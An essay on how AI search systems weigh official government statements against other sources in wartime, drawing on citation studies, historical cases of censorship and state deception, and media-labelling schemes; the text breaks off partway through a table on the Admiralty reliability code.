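# How AI systems should weigh official government sources during armed conflict

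## What the system has to decide and which sources it meets

The US military's command for the Middle East, CENTCOM (2026), denies that American forces struck the Iranian city of Lamerd on 28 February 2026, but six weapons experts interviewed for the Associated Press' *New US missile appears to have left wide path of death* (2026) believe that American missiles hit it. An AI system asked what happened there has to answer from contradictory sources. The same difficulty comes up in every war. A party to the conflict (a government or armed group that is fighting, or directly taking part through its forces) often knows more than anyone else about what its own weapons did, because it holds the launch records and targeting data. It also has the strongest motive to misreport what they show.

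This problem arises for retrieval-using models, which are language models that search for documents and answer from what they find. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. A source gains or loses weight at every step between the question and the answer, mostly through design choices that developers made for other reasons, such as relevance or cost.

### From question to answer

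The model first has to decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, its Claude models search when a question concerns recent events and answer from memory when it concerns established facts. A strike from last week calls for a search. For a strike from two years ago, on which an inquiry has since reported, the model might search or answer from memory, and if it doesn't search, the sources carry whatever weight training gave them. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and found no cited website in 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's. Both models are now several generations old, and an answer without citations may still rest on a search, so those figures are only a rough sign of how often models answer from memory.

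If the model does search, it writes its own queries. It may turn one question into several related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says the user's approximate location and saved memories can affect how ChatGPT rewrites a question, so people in Tehran and Texas who type the same words may get different searches.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured how much a model rewrites a question before searching. They sent 651 questions about American home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, through ChatGPT's programming interface, 13 times over. The model split each question into about four queries, kept 43% of the question's words, and added a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28% of the queries. Its memory drove much of this. A brand that the model would have recommended without searching appeared in its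 queries in 67% of cases, against 11% for other brands. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. These were shopping questions put to a small model, so the numbers probably don't carry over to wars, but the mechanism plausibly does. Asked about an airstrike, a model might add the name of a ministry or a military command instead of a brand, and a query containing "CENTCOM statement" will mostly bring back CENTCOM's statement and copies of it.

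A search can only return pages that the search company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, could read. OpenAI makes this a condition of appearing in ChatGPT's results. Many newspapers refuse AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file shut out at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

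That gap overstates the loss for search, because some of these crawlers collect training data, and a newspaper can block those while allowing a search crawler. But 40 to 50% of the reputable sites also blocked ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages on a user's behalf. The study did not cover government websites, but a ministry that wants its version widely read has little reason to block crawlers. The independent account may therefore already be missing when the system starts ranking sources.

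The system next ranks the pages it has found. OpenAI describes its ranking method only as "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information." Chen and Koudas, who studied the system from outside, found that ChatGPT's model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Websites that were already part of the model's knowledge ranked higher, and even at equal rank they had 1.6 times the odds of being cited.

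Pages were also cited more often than others on the same website when their titles and paragraphs more closely matched the questions people ask. A press office gets this advantage with little effort when it puts the accusation it is denying in the headline, as CENTCOM did with "CENTCOM Refutes Media Claims of U.S. Strikes in Lamerd, Iran."

The system then places the retrieved text in the model's context, the text it reads as it writes. The basic version of Anthropic's tool includes every search result. In newer versions, the model first writes code to filter the results, which saves money on long searches. A filter that keeps the sentences about the strike could easily drop a line at the bottom disclosing that the reporter worked under military censorship. Besides the text, each result includes only an address, a title and the date of the site's last update. No field identifies who controls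 the publisher, so the model must already have that information or infer it.

The order of the pages in the context may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. When Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources in different orders, ChatGPT's small model cited a source 60% of the time if it came first and 43% if it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such difference. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested the larger GPT-5.4, which cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a results list and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. When the researchers swapped two pages that supported the same fact, the effect shrank to 7.9 percentage points, and to zero in a second test. Most of the top position's advantage therefore seems to come from better pages being ranked there. Layout had a clearer effect. A page with headings and lists received half a citation more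 per answer than a version with the same facts in continuous prose. Government fact sheets tend to use headings and lists, while long investigations tend to be written in continuous prose.

The model then writes its answer. When passages conflict, it already tends to favour some kinds of sources over others, though no one deliberately trained it to. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that open models favour governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals, unless the less favoured source repeats its claim.

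The system chooses its citations last, and they show only a small part of this process. The engines that Zhang and colleagues tested cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while a page of ordinary search results listed 10.3. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) counted more than 366,000 citations, of which 9% went to news, mostly to a small number of outlets. News sources with low credibility ratings rarely appeared, which is somewhat reassuring, but those ratings don't measure the credibility of a defence ministry. Citations also vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh had the model write its answer again from an identical record of searches, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a given page changed.

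### The kinds of source

The table groups the sources found in a search about a war according to who can direct them and what they can observe. Neither factor establishes whether a particular claim is true.

| Kind of source | What it is | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Claims in the name of a government, ministry or military, by a spokesperson, document or account | Its own orders, launches and losses |
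| State-controlled media | Outlets whose editorial decisions a government can direct, whoever funds them | Places and people that the government closes to other reporters |
| Public-service media | Outlets that a state funds, but whose editors law and practice protect from its direction | Much the same as independent reporters |
| Independent reporting | Journalism whose editors answer to no party to the conflict, though censorship or limits on access may still constrain it | Witnesses and officials, and the site itself if the authorities allow it |
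| Open-source investigators | Groups that work from public photos, videos, satellite images and posts | Whatever somebody has filmed or photographed |
| Humanitarian and UN bodies | Aid organisations, UN agencies and UN fact-finding missions | Hospitals, survivors and displaced people, seldom military records |
| Anonymous officials | Government staff whom a reporter quotes without naming | Internal reports and arguments, from one desk |

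State funding alone doesn't make an outlet state-controlled media. The BBC gets most of its money from a compulsory licence fee, but it counts as public-service media because ministers cannot order its editors to run or drop a story. A privately owned outlet counts as state-controlled media if its owner takes instructions from the government.

One page often contains several kinds of source. The Associated Press is independent, but its report on Lamerd takes the death toll from Iranian officials. It also checks the measurements of Airwars, a London group of open-source investigators, partly against Iranian media reports of where people died. State media can likewise carry independent findings. Press TV's *US 'precision' missiles fired at Iran killed civilians 50 meters from impact* (2026) reported the same 50-metre finding a day later, though its headline dropped the AP headline's qualification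 that a US missile "appears" to have done the damage. A system that only labels whole pages will treat an Iranian official's death toll as independent reporting, and Airwars' measurements as Iranian propaganda.

Claims from anonymous officials are the easiest to misclassify, because they appear under a newspaper's name. The newspaper vouches that a real official with some access made the claim, but usually not that the claim is true. The official may be exposing something the government wants to hide, or may be repeating the government's position without being accountable for it, and the story rarely gives a model enough information to tell which.

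### Three questions that need different sources

People ask three kinds of questions about a government at war: what it said, what it intends or has ordered, and what happened. They mix these freely, as in "Did the US bomb Lamerd or did they deny it?"

A government's own page is the best evidence of what it said. Second-hand versions can differ from the original even when nobody is lying. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted the American denial faithfully in *CENTCOM denies claims of US strikes on school in Iran’s Lamerd*, but its headline mentions a school, while the release refers to a sports hall and a residential area. Official pages also have gaps, since governments don't publish a notice when they decline to comment. BBC News (2026) reported that CENTCOM had declined to comment three days before it issued the denial.

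An official page is partial evidence of a government's intentions and orders. A published mobilisation decree or airspace closure is the order itself, so no newspaper report is better proof that the order exists. But it doesn't show whether troops will obey or whether the government means what it announces, since a threat may be a bluff and a promise of restraint may be meant for foreign audiences. Official pages also omit secret orders. So a system needs to consider troop movements, past conduct and sometimes anonymous officials' accounts alongside the official text.

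An official statement about what happened is testimony from someone with a stake in the answer. The official may well be better placed than anyone to know, but may also face disgrace or prosecution depending on the answer. The system should consider such testimony and check it against accounts from people who have less at stake.

All three can appear in one short text. CENTCOM's release conclusively proves that the command denied the strike. Its statement that US forces "do not target civilians" is some evidence of American policy. Its statement that they launched nothing within 30 miles of the city that day is a claim about events, which a system can attribute to CENTCOM but cannot treat as settled on CENTCOM's word.

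This is why one fixed ranking of sources cannot work, and why the weight given to a source has to depend on the question as well. A system that always ranks governments first will quote them correctly but also accept their claims about their own airstrikes. If it ranks them last, it will use a newspaper's paraphrase of a decree over the decree itself. A ban on state-controlled media would exclude TASS's accurate quotation along with anything false the agency publishes. Most current controls are similarly blunt. Anthropic's tool lets a developer list web domains to allow or to block, but a developer cannot use the list to accept a ministry's site as a source for its official statements while treating its claims about its own bombing with doubt.

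### Two opposite errors

Deference means accepting a claim more readily than the speaker's record and evidence warrant, because the speaker has official standing. A system would be deferring if it answered "no US strike took place in Lamerd" based only on the denial, or if it treated Iran's account of the strike as settled because a ministry had issued it.

The opposite error is reflexive distrust, which means dismissing a claim because an official made it. This can look rigorous, but it also does harm, because governments issue accurate evacuation warnings, admit some of their mistakes, and sometimes provide the only casualty figures that exist. A cruder form of the error treats a denial as evidence of guilt, even though innocent governments issue denials as well as guilty ones.

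A system can make both errors in a single answer, typically by believing one side's officials and dismissing the other's. The only protection is to ask the same questions about every government: what it was in a position to know, what it stood to gain, and what other evidence there is. Dismissal is harder to catch than deference. Deference usually leaves a flat statement in the answer that readers can check against other sources, but they can't check a warning or a death toll that the system has silently left out.

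## How governments at war have controlled information

When an AI model searches for news of a war, it finds both what governments published and what they allowed others to see and print. Historians, official inquiries and declassified files show how some of this kind of material from earlier wars came to be wrong, and how long the errors lasted.

### Censorship and criminal penalties

The simplest method is to forbid publication. On 27 October 1914 a German mine sank HMS Audacious, one of Britain's newest battleships, off the north coast of Ireland. Passengers on a passing liner photographed the ship and American newspapers ran the story, but the Admiralty kept the loss secret and British editors cooperated. The Admiralty did not announce the sinking until 14 November 1918, three days after the armistice.

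Israel still has a military censor, under emergency regulations inherited from British rule, and news outlets must submit articles on security matters to it before publishing them. In April 1984 Israeli commandos stormed a hijacked bus, and officials first said that all four Palestinian hijackers died as a result. But agents of the Shin Bet, the internal security service, had killed two of them after capture. The censor blocked a photograph of one of the two being led away alive. When the newspaper *Hadashot* reported without permission that the defence minister had set up an inquiry, the censor closed the paper for several days. The inquiry's finding became public about six weeks after the hijacking.

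Russia's law of 4 March 2022 sets a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces. In practice, courts have judged what is false by the defence ministry's statements. The ministry said the evidence of killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, was staged, but UN human rights investigators documented dozens of unlawful killings of civilians there. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for discussing Bucha on YouTube. The ministry has never corrected its account.

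Russia's state-controlled media also repeated the government's claims about its aims. *Behind the Enemy News* (2025) describes how RT and RIA Novosti presented the invasion as a "special military operation" and said Russia did not intend to annex Ukrainian territory. Seven months later, President Vladimir Putin proclaimed the annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

Laws like this make agreement between sources weaker evidence that a claim is true. If twenty Russian websites repeat the ministry's account and none disputes it, an AI system can infer what Russian publishers can safely print, but very little about what happened.

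### Control of access

A government can also control information by deciding which journalists reach the battlefield. About thirty journalists, all working for British outlets, sailed with the force that retook the Falkland Islands in 1982. They depended on the navy to transport them and to send their reports, which officials on board read first. Some television film took about three weeks to reach London. On the eve of the main landing, the defence ministry's top civil servant, Frank Cooper, told journalists in London not to expect a D-Day-style assault. Troops went ashore at San Carlos within a day. Cooper later admitted to a parliamentary committee that he had not told the whole truth. Most people would forgive a deception that protected soldiers for one night, but an AI system answering questions that evening would still have repeated it.

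In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military took small pools of reporters to units of its choosing and reviewed their copy before other outlets could use it. Reporters could film Patriot missiles being fired at Iraqi Scuds, but they couldn't see the data on what the Patriots hit. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. In September 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The true success rate may have been higher, but the evidence did not support Bush's figure.

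The Pentagon relaxed its control over reporters in 2003, when it let some 600 of them live with military units during the invasion of Iraq. Critics reasonably worried that reporters would identify with the soldiers who protected them. But the arrangement also helped a reporter quickly correct an official account. On 31 March 2003, American soldiers fired on a car full of civilians at a checkpoint near Najaf. The military said that the soldiers had fired warning shots first and that seven people had died. William Branigin of *The Washington Post*, who was embedded with the unit, reported within a day that ten had died and that a captain had shouted at his men for not firing a warning shot soon enough.

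Governments can also restrict reporters' access to military headquarters. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked reporters with building passes to accept rules under which they could lose the pass for seeking information that officials had not authorised. Most large news organisations, including Fox News and *The New York Times*, handed their passes back. The *Times* sued, and by mid-2026 the dispute had moved to a rule requiring reporters to have an escort inside the building. A federal judge held that this rule probably violates the constitution's protection of the press, according to Scripps News' *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight* (2026). On 16 July an appeals court let the rule stand while the appeal was pending. *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) says the panel "overturned" the judge's decision, but Law360's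 *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule* more accurately describes the ruling as a pause on a preliminary injunction. The escort rule probably makes it harder for reporters to find an official willing to contradict the briefing, though it doesn't stop them from examining a bomb site.

Keeping reporters out can also leave the other side's officials as the only source. Molad, an Israeli think tank, notes that Israel kept independent journalists out of Gaza for two years while its army refused to publish figures for civilian deaths. The only count available was from Gaza's health ministry, which answers to Hamas.

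### Fabrication and selective release

In 1940 the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, murdered nearly 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and other prisoners, thousands of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. German troops found the graves, and the German government announced the discovery in April 1943. The Soviet government blamed the Germans and, after retaking the area, held an inquiry which concluded that German units had shot the prisoners in August 1941. According to the US National Archives' summary of the case, a medical commission organised by Germany had correctly dated the killings to 1940, and Germany then used the finding to try to split the Allies. Nazi Germany told the truth about who was responsible for the killings, despite its obvious motive to lie and its appalling record.

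Moscow gave an early sign that it feared an inspection of the graves at Katyn. *The Katyn Forest Massacre*, the report of a U.S. House committee that investigated in 1951 and 1952, says that Moscow ignored a Red Cross request in April 1943 for a neutral investigation. In January 1944, Soviet officials instead took Western correspondents to the graves, along with Kathleen Harriman, the American ambassador's daughter, who reported that the Germans had probably carried out the massacre.

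Britain and the United States had their own reason to leave the matter alone, since they needed the Red Army. *Germans find bodies at Katyn* quotes Winston Churchill telling his foreign secretary, on 28 April 1943, that there was "no use prowling morbidly round" the graves. He wrote this before reading his own diplomat's report, which pointed to Soviet guilt. *Maisky telegram to USSR* (1943), the Soviet ambassador's account of a meeting with Churchill, describes the prime minister as confident that he could contain the story in Britain and more worried about American opinion.

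The House committee unanimously found the NKVD responsible, but the US government maintained until 1990 that it could not determine guilt conclusively, CBS News reported from files declassified in 2012. The Soviet Union admitted responsibility in a TASS statement on 13 April 1990, exactly 47 years after the German announcement, according to The Moscow Times' *On This Day* (2019).

The Gulf of Tonkin reports of August 1964 show how genuine material can support a false claim. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox on 2 August, an attack that *Truth About Tonkin* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2008) treats as beyond doubt. The Johnson administration announced a second attack on 4 August, bombed North Vietnamese naval bases, and obtained a congressional resolution that opened the way to full-scale war. Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts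 foreign communications, concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that there was no second attack. North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

Hanyok worked from 122 relevant intelligence reports; the agency's official version had used 15. He found that the agency had left nearly 90% of the available intercepts out of the summaries it sent to officials. The rest included fragments taken out of context and translations that changed without explanation. The administration's main proof, supposedly a North Vietnamese report on the battle, combined two unrelated messages. In Hanyok's account, people at the agency wanted to support the Navy's claim and passed on only what fitted it, though he doesn't call this a conspiracy. They did so even though the commander at the scene, Captain John Herrick, had radioed his doubts within hours.

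The NSA's policy director disputed parts of Hanyok's study. But his reply, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), grants that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack, so the finding about what happened at sea is firmer than the one about how analysts handled the evidence. Journalists and historians had doubted the second attack since the 1960s, but the agency did not release the study until November 2005, 41 years after the reported attack and more than four years after Hanyok wrote it. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, cites a *New York Times* report that senior officials had feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

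A government can also hide that it is the source of a claim. In October 1990 a 15-year-old girl, introduced only as Nayirah, told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die. President Bush repeated the story, and several senators cited it before voting for war. Amnesty International endorsed it in December 1990, putting the number of babies at more than 300, then withdrew its support in April 1991 after finding no reliable evidence. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. A public relations firm had arranged her appearance for a campaign that the Kuwaiti government paid for.

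The claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003 were a different kind of failure, because many of the officials who made them believed them. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. That claim rested largely on the word of one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. In July 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the main judgements in the government's assessment. It also found that the public version of the assessment left out caveats and dissents from the classified version, so the public, as in 1964, did not see doubts that had been recorded inside the government. That autumn, American-led inspectors reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

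### Why independent reporting repeats official errors

A free press often fails to catch such things, and Bennett proposed a reason in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990). According to his indexing hypothesis, journalists at leading outlets "index" the range of views in their news and editorials to the range that officials express in mainstream government debate. Outsiders get a respectful hearing mostly when they say something that some officials are already saying. Coverage therefore includes a wider range of views when officials disagree than when they agree, whatever the public thinks.

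Bennett tested this on American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, using 2,148 news and opinion items from *The New York Times* between January 1983 and October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in the news reports, 604 came from US government institutions and 139 from Americans outside government. Over 17 periods, opposition on the paper's opinion pages rose and fell with the congressional opposition reported in its news pages. The correlation was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure, where 1 would be a perfect match. In spring 1986 a White House campaign overcame the opposition in the House. Congressional opposition fell from 19% to 5% of reported opinion, and the paper's own opposition fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although polls over the whole dispute averaged almost 60% against the policy.

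But Bennett took Congress's views from the same newspaper, so a newspaper that misreported Congress would have appeared to follow it. Zaller and Chiu (1999) avoided this problem in *Government's Little Helper* by measuring opinion in Congress mainly from votes and floor speeches. They compared it with the slant of *Time* and *Newsweek* in 35 foreign policy crises from 1945 to 1991 and again found a correlation of 0.63. The amount of coverage seemed to follow Congress too. When Congress stayed silent on the Soviet takeover of Poland in 1945, the two magazines published six paragraphs about it between them.

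But in seven crises of the 1990s, the link between coverage and opinion in Congress was only about a fifth as strong. Zaller and Chiu attributed the difference to the enemy, because coverage had followed Congress closely when the adversary was communist and loosely when it wasn't. Military setbacks also made the magazines less hawkish regardless of what Congress thought. The correlation alone can't show that the press followed Congress. Politicians may follow the press, or both may react alike because they share a culture, though the tests Zaller and Chiu could run gave these explanations little support.

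Matt Guardino and Danny Hayes examined all 908 stories about Iraq on ABC and CBS from August 2002 to the start of the war in 2003. Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008) summarises their finding that opposition Democrats and anti-war groups were barely heard. CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI* points out that the quotations were still 34% supportive, 35% neutral and 30% opposed, because nearly all the opposition came from foreigners. In *Influence from Abroad*, Hayes and Guardino argue that reporters who want conflict and balance turn to foreign officials when their own government's politicians agree. This gives a retrieval system a practical reason to search beyond the warring countries' press, though most of those foreign critics were officials too. The hypothesis may not hold outside the United States, since *Unamerican Views* (Sabry, 2017)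 reports an international comparison in which it failed to fit other countries' media.

These studies measure opinions about policy, and none checked whether the reported facts were true. The evidence that independent outlets also repeat false claims comes from individual cases. In May 2004 *The New York Times* acknowledged that some of its pre-war coverage of Iraq had not been as rigorous as it should have been, and that it had let questionable claims stand unchallenged. Bennett describes an earlier case of the same habit, in which an ABC News executive defended a slanted segment on Central America by saying it accurately described the government's analysis. That may well have been true, but viewers had no independent check on whether the analysis was right.

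Independent news outlets can still get their facts from the same sources. Ten independent newspapers reporting a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964 all depended on the same few officials.

### Official claims that proved right

From late 2021 American officials warned that Russia might invade Ukraine, and on 18 February 2022 President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to. Moscow denied it. Ukraine's president complained that the warnings were spreading panic, French intelligence thought an invasion unlikely, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February. Many doubters remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons. They were right to ask for evidence, and the US government kept much of it secret. When a State Department spokesman said that Russia was planning a staged video as a pretext, an Associated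 Press reporter pressed him for proof and got none, and the video never appeared. American officials also wrongly feared that Kyiv would fall within days. But their central claim was correct, and outsiders could check part of it because commercial satellites had photographed the Russian build-up. Before the Iraq war, only a few intelligence services could check the weapons claims of the Iraqi informant known as Curveball.

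The Gaza health ministry's death counts in earlier rounds of fighting differed from the final figures by at most 3.8%, according to Molad, which cites published research. Many governments and commentators dismiss the ministry's counts because Hamas runs the territory, but that record makes it hard to justify rejecting them without examination. The ministry compiled its later counts while Israeli attacks were wrecking the hospitals that supplied the data, so the earlier record doesn't prove that those counts are accurate.

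Britain's policy in the Second World War was to mostly tell the truth, partly because of its propaganda in the First. In 1917 British newspapers, with official encouragement, reported that Germany was boiling down its soldiers' corpses for fat. The foreign secretary accepted in Parliament in 1925 that the story was false, and the memory of it later made some people doubt true reports of Nazi killings. British propagandists of the 1940s argued that listeners would believe the BBC's reports of victories if it also admitted defeats.

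The policy had large exceptions. The Air Ministry claimed that its pilots had shot down 185 German aircraft on 15 September 1940, but German records later showed about 60. British agencies ran radio stations that pretended to be German. On Katyn, officials kept quiet in public about what they believed in private. Długołęcki's study of British policy takes its title, *Privately, of course, there is no reason to doubt that the Russians*, from what one of them wrote. Still, the argument for truthfulness was based on self-interest, and it applies to any government that expects people to check some of its claims and needs them to believe later ones.

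### What the cases can't measure

Correcting the official account took anywhere from a day, at Najaf, to 47 years, for Katyn. Corrections tended to come quickly when an outsider had been present and slowly when the only proof was in a government's files. A system should therefore be warier when early reports all agree about something that only one government could observe.

But famous cases can't provide an error rate. Historians write about the Gulf of Tonkin claim because it was false, mattered greatly and was eventually exposed. Few write about the thousands of accurate casualty notices and ship movement reports that the same government issued, and nobody can write about lies that were never exposed. These histories would look much the same whether officials were wrong in 2% of their wartime claims or in 30%.

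The sample of documented lies is also skewed toward countries that release their records. Hanyok's study became public through a freedom-of-information request, and Britain and the United States hold legislative inquiries and open many of their old files. According to the Hoover Institution's account of Katyn, Soviet and Russian leaders denied responsibility until denial was impossible and then admitted as little as they could. A model that judged governments by the number of documented lies in its training data would therefore trust the ones that keep their archives closed.

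## Labelling who controls a source and rating its reliability

A model that retrieves sources can record who controls them, even though nobody can reliably count a government's wartime lies. For each source, it needs to record who, if anyone, can direct what the source publishes, and whether that controller is a party to the conflict the user is asking about. The system has to check the second point again for each question. For example, the Russian government controls TASS and is fighting in Ukraine, but when TASS covers American strikes on Iran, that government has taken a side without, as far as anyone has shown, having forces in the fight.

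### Three sets of labels

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), published its labels on 19 March 2025. It wanted to map the networks that Russia and China use to influence opinion abroad. The outlets that the two governments run openly are just "the tip of the iceberg", in the words of Eunews' *The galaxy of foreign interference operations in Brussels crosshairs* (2025). EEAS's *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* introduces the scheme as the "FIMI Exposure Matrix". It has four levels:

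- official state channels, such as a ministry's website
- state-controlled outlets, such as RT
- state-linked channels, which don't disclose their connection to a state
- state-aligned channels, which behave like the others but which investigators can't tie to a state directly

The EEAS treats the first two levels as overt and the last two as covert. According to EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project against Russian disinformation, the evidence for a label can include an outlet's declared affiliation and records of who funds it.

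The fourth level, "state-aligned", is risky for a system that answers questions about wars, because it records resemblance rather than control. A blogger who agrees with Moscow unprompted could be labelled this way. Investigators also often can't tell who is behind a campaign. The EEAS's fourth annual report (2026), which the Social Science Research Council summarises, ties 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and names no state for the rest. A system should probably treat "state-aligned" as meaning that it is unknown who controls the source.

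The scheme also covers only some governments. EEAS's *The threat landscape* explains that the service focuses "in particular on Russia and China". That focus suits a European diplomatic service. But a model relying on these labels in the Ukraine war would have some for Russia's outlets but none for Ukraine's "telemarathon", the joint news broadcast that Ukrainian channels launched with government backing after the invasion.

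The State Media Matrix, a scholarly scheme, applies the same criteria to every country. In *A Typology*, Dragomir (2022) sorts state and public media by who funds an outlet, who owns or governs it, and whether its editors are autonomous. The Communication Initiative lists the seven models that result. The government controls funding, governance and editorial decisions in "state-controlled media" and none of them in "independent public media". In two "captured" models, one public and one private, it controls editorial decisions but not both funding and governance. In the remaining three, the state funds the outlet, manages it or does both, but the editors still decide what to publish.

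The Media and Journalism Research Center's *The State of State Media 2021* (2021) applied the matrix to 546 outlets in 151 countries and found that 436 lacked editorial independence. Of the other 110, only 18 qualified as independent public service media, and 11 of those were in Europe. The 2024 edition covers 601 media organisations in 170 countries, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024).

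Captured private media are the hardest for a retrieval system to spot, because the page itself may not show that people linked to the state control the outlet. Dragomir applies the label only when such people control coverage persistently and systematically, so an ordinary partisan newspaper doesn't qualify. But the matrix classifies media outlets, so it doesn't cover a defence ministry's Telegram channel, and it doesn't record who is at war with whom.

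Wikipedia's volunteer editors instead judge whether an article may rely on a source. Their list of "perennial sources" grades outlets that editors have repeatedly debated as generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable or deprecated, which means editors should avoid the source in almost all cases. RT, Sputnik and Press TV are deprecated. Editors have accepted China's Xinhua agency as a source for the Chinese government's positions but distrusted it on subjects where that government has a stake. Judging a source subject by subject comes close to what is needed in wartime, though the grades reflect the views of whoever joined the debate, mostly in English.

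### Al Jazeera and Anadolu

Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, and a member of the ruling family has chaired the network for most of its history. The network maintains that its editors are independent. Critics say it covers Qatar far more gently than it covers other Arab states. Dragomir's 2021 study lists Qatar among the countries where captured private media are usually found, but that doesn't settle whether Al Jazeera is captured. Wikipedia's list has long rated Al Jazeera as generally reliable, with warnings that its Arabic service is weaker than its English one and that some Wikipedia editors consider the network partisan on the Arab–Israeli conflict.

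The second entry, on who is fighting, varies even more. In 2011 Qatari jets joined NATO's campaign in Libya, so Al Jazeera was covering a war to which its funder was a party. In the Gaza war that began in 2023, Qatar had no forces fighting, but it hosted Hamas's political leaders and mediated. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and Qatari air defences fired back, which arguably made Qatar a party to the conflict that evening. A label that records only "Qatari, state-funded" does not distinguish between these cases.

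Anadolu is easier to classify by control because it is Turkey's state news agency and the government has decisive influence over its management. But that label is the same whether or not Turkey is a party to the conflict Anadolu is covering. Turkey was one when its troops attacked Afrin in northern Syria in 2018, and it isn't one in Ukraine, even though a Turkish company sells Kyiv drones. Wikipedia's editors reached no consensus on the agency's reliability for general topics and rated it generally unreliable on controversial subjects and international politics. Separating the topics helps, but Anadolu's coverage of Afrin and Ukraine still gets the same rating.

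In cases like these, a system would do better to store the evidence than a yes-or-no label. It can record that Qatar funds Al Jazeera, that members of the ruling family have chaired it, and that people dispute how far the government directs its coverage. Each entry also needs a date, because control can change. Voice of America is funded by the US government, but a legal "firewall" bars officials from directing its news, so it counts as public-service media as long as officials respect that firewall. In March 2025 the Trump administration put nearly all of its staff on leave, so anyone labelling its later output has to check again who decides what it publishes.

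### Excluding an outlet or labelling it

Since 2 March 2022, the EU has banned companies from broadcasting RT and Sputnik in the EU or helping others do so. The European Commission told Google that the ban also covered search results. The EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022 as a proportionate response to propaganda for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Exclusion also has practical advantages for a retrieval system. It requires almost no resources, and it works even if a label would have had no effect on the model's answer. The model never receives the excluded page, so the page's confident wording or convenient layout can't influence the answer.

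But state media are sometimes the first or only record of what a government said. In April 2025 North Korea confirmed through its state news agency, KCNA, that it had sent troops to fight for Russia. The Soviet Union admitted its guilt for the Katyn massacre through TASS. On 26 February 2022 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti published, then deleted, an article celebrating a victory in Ukraine that had not happened. Though false, the article is valuable evidence of what someone in Moscow had expected. The EU banned RIA Novosti in May 2024.

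Governments at war also ban each other's media, so an AI system that copied their lists would exclude outlets because of those governments' disputes. Russia blocked the websites of 81 European outlets in June 2024. Israel shut down Al Jazeera's operations in the country in May 2024, when the network still had reporters in Gaza and foreign journalists could not enter independently. A company has to obey the law where it operates, but it can tell users that a legal ban has removed a source, so that they don't assume the source published nothing. Banning a web domain also leaves copies of its articles on other sites, often with no sign of where they came from.

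Labels can also mislead. In April 2023 Twitter labelled NPR, an American public broadcaster, "US state-affiliated media", the term it used for Russia's RT. But NPR got only about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government, and no official could direct its editors. Twitter changed the wording after protests and soon dropped such labels.

On balance, labelling is a better default than exclusion, provided the label limits what the system may use the source for. A system could accept RIA Novosti as evidence that Russia announced something, but require other evidence for what happened on the battlefield. Exclusion makes more sense for sites that fake their identity, such as the copies of *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* that the Russian campaign Doppelganger set up from 2022. Those pages aren't good evidence even of what Moscow officially said.

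### The Admiralty code

Knowing who controls a source doesn't show how often it is right. Intelligence services' standard method for recording reliability is the Admiralty code. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division devised it around the time of the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The table follows the US Army's wording.

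| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources agree, and it is logical and consistent |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid information in the past | 2 | Probably true: no confirmation, but logical and consistent with other information |
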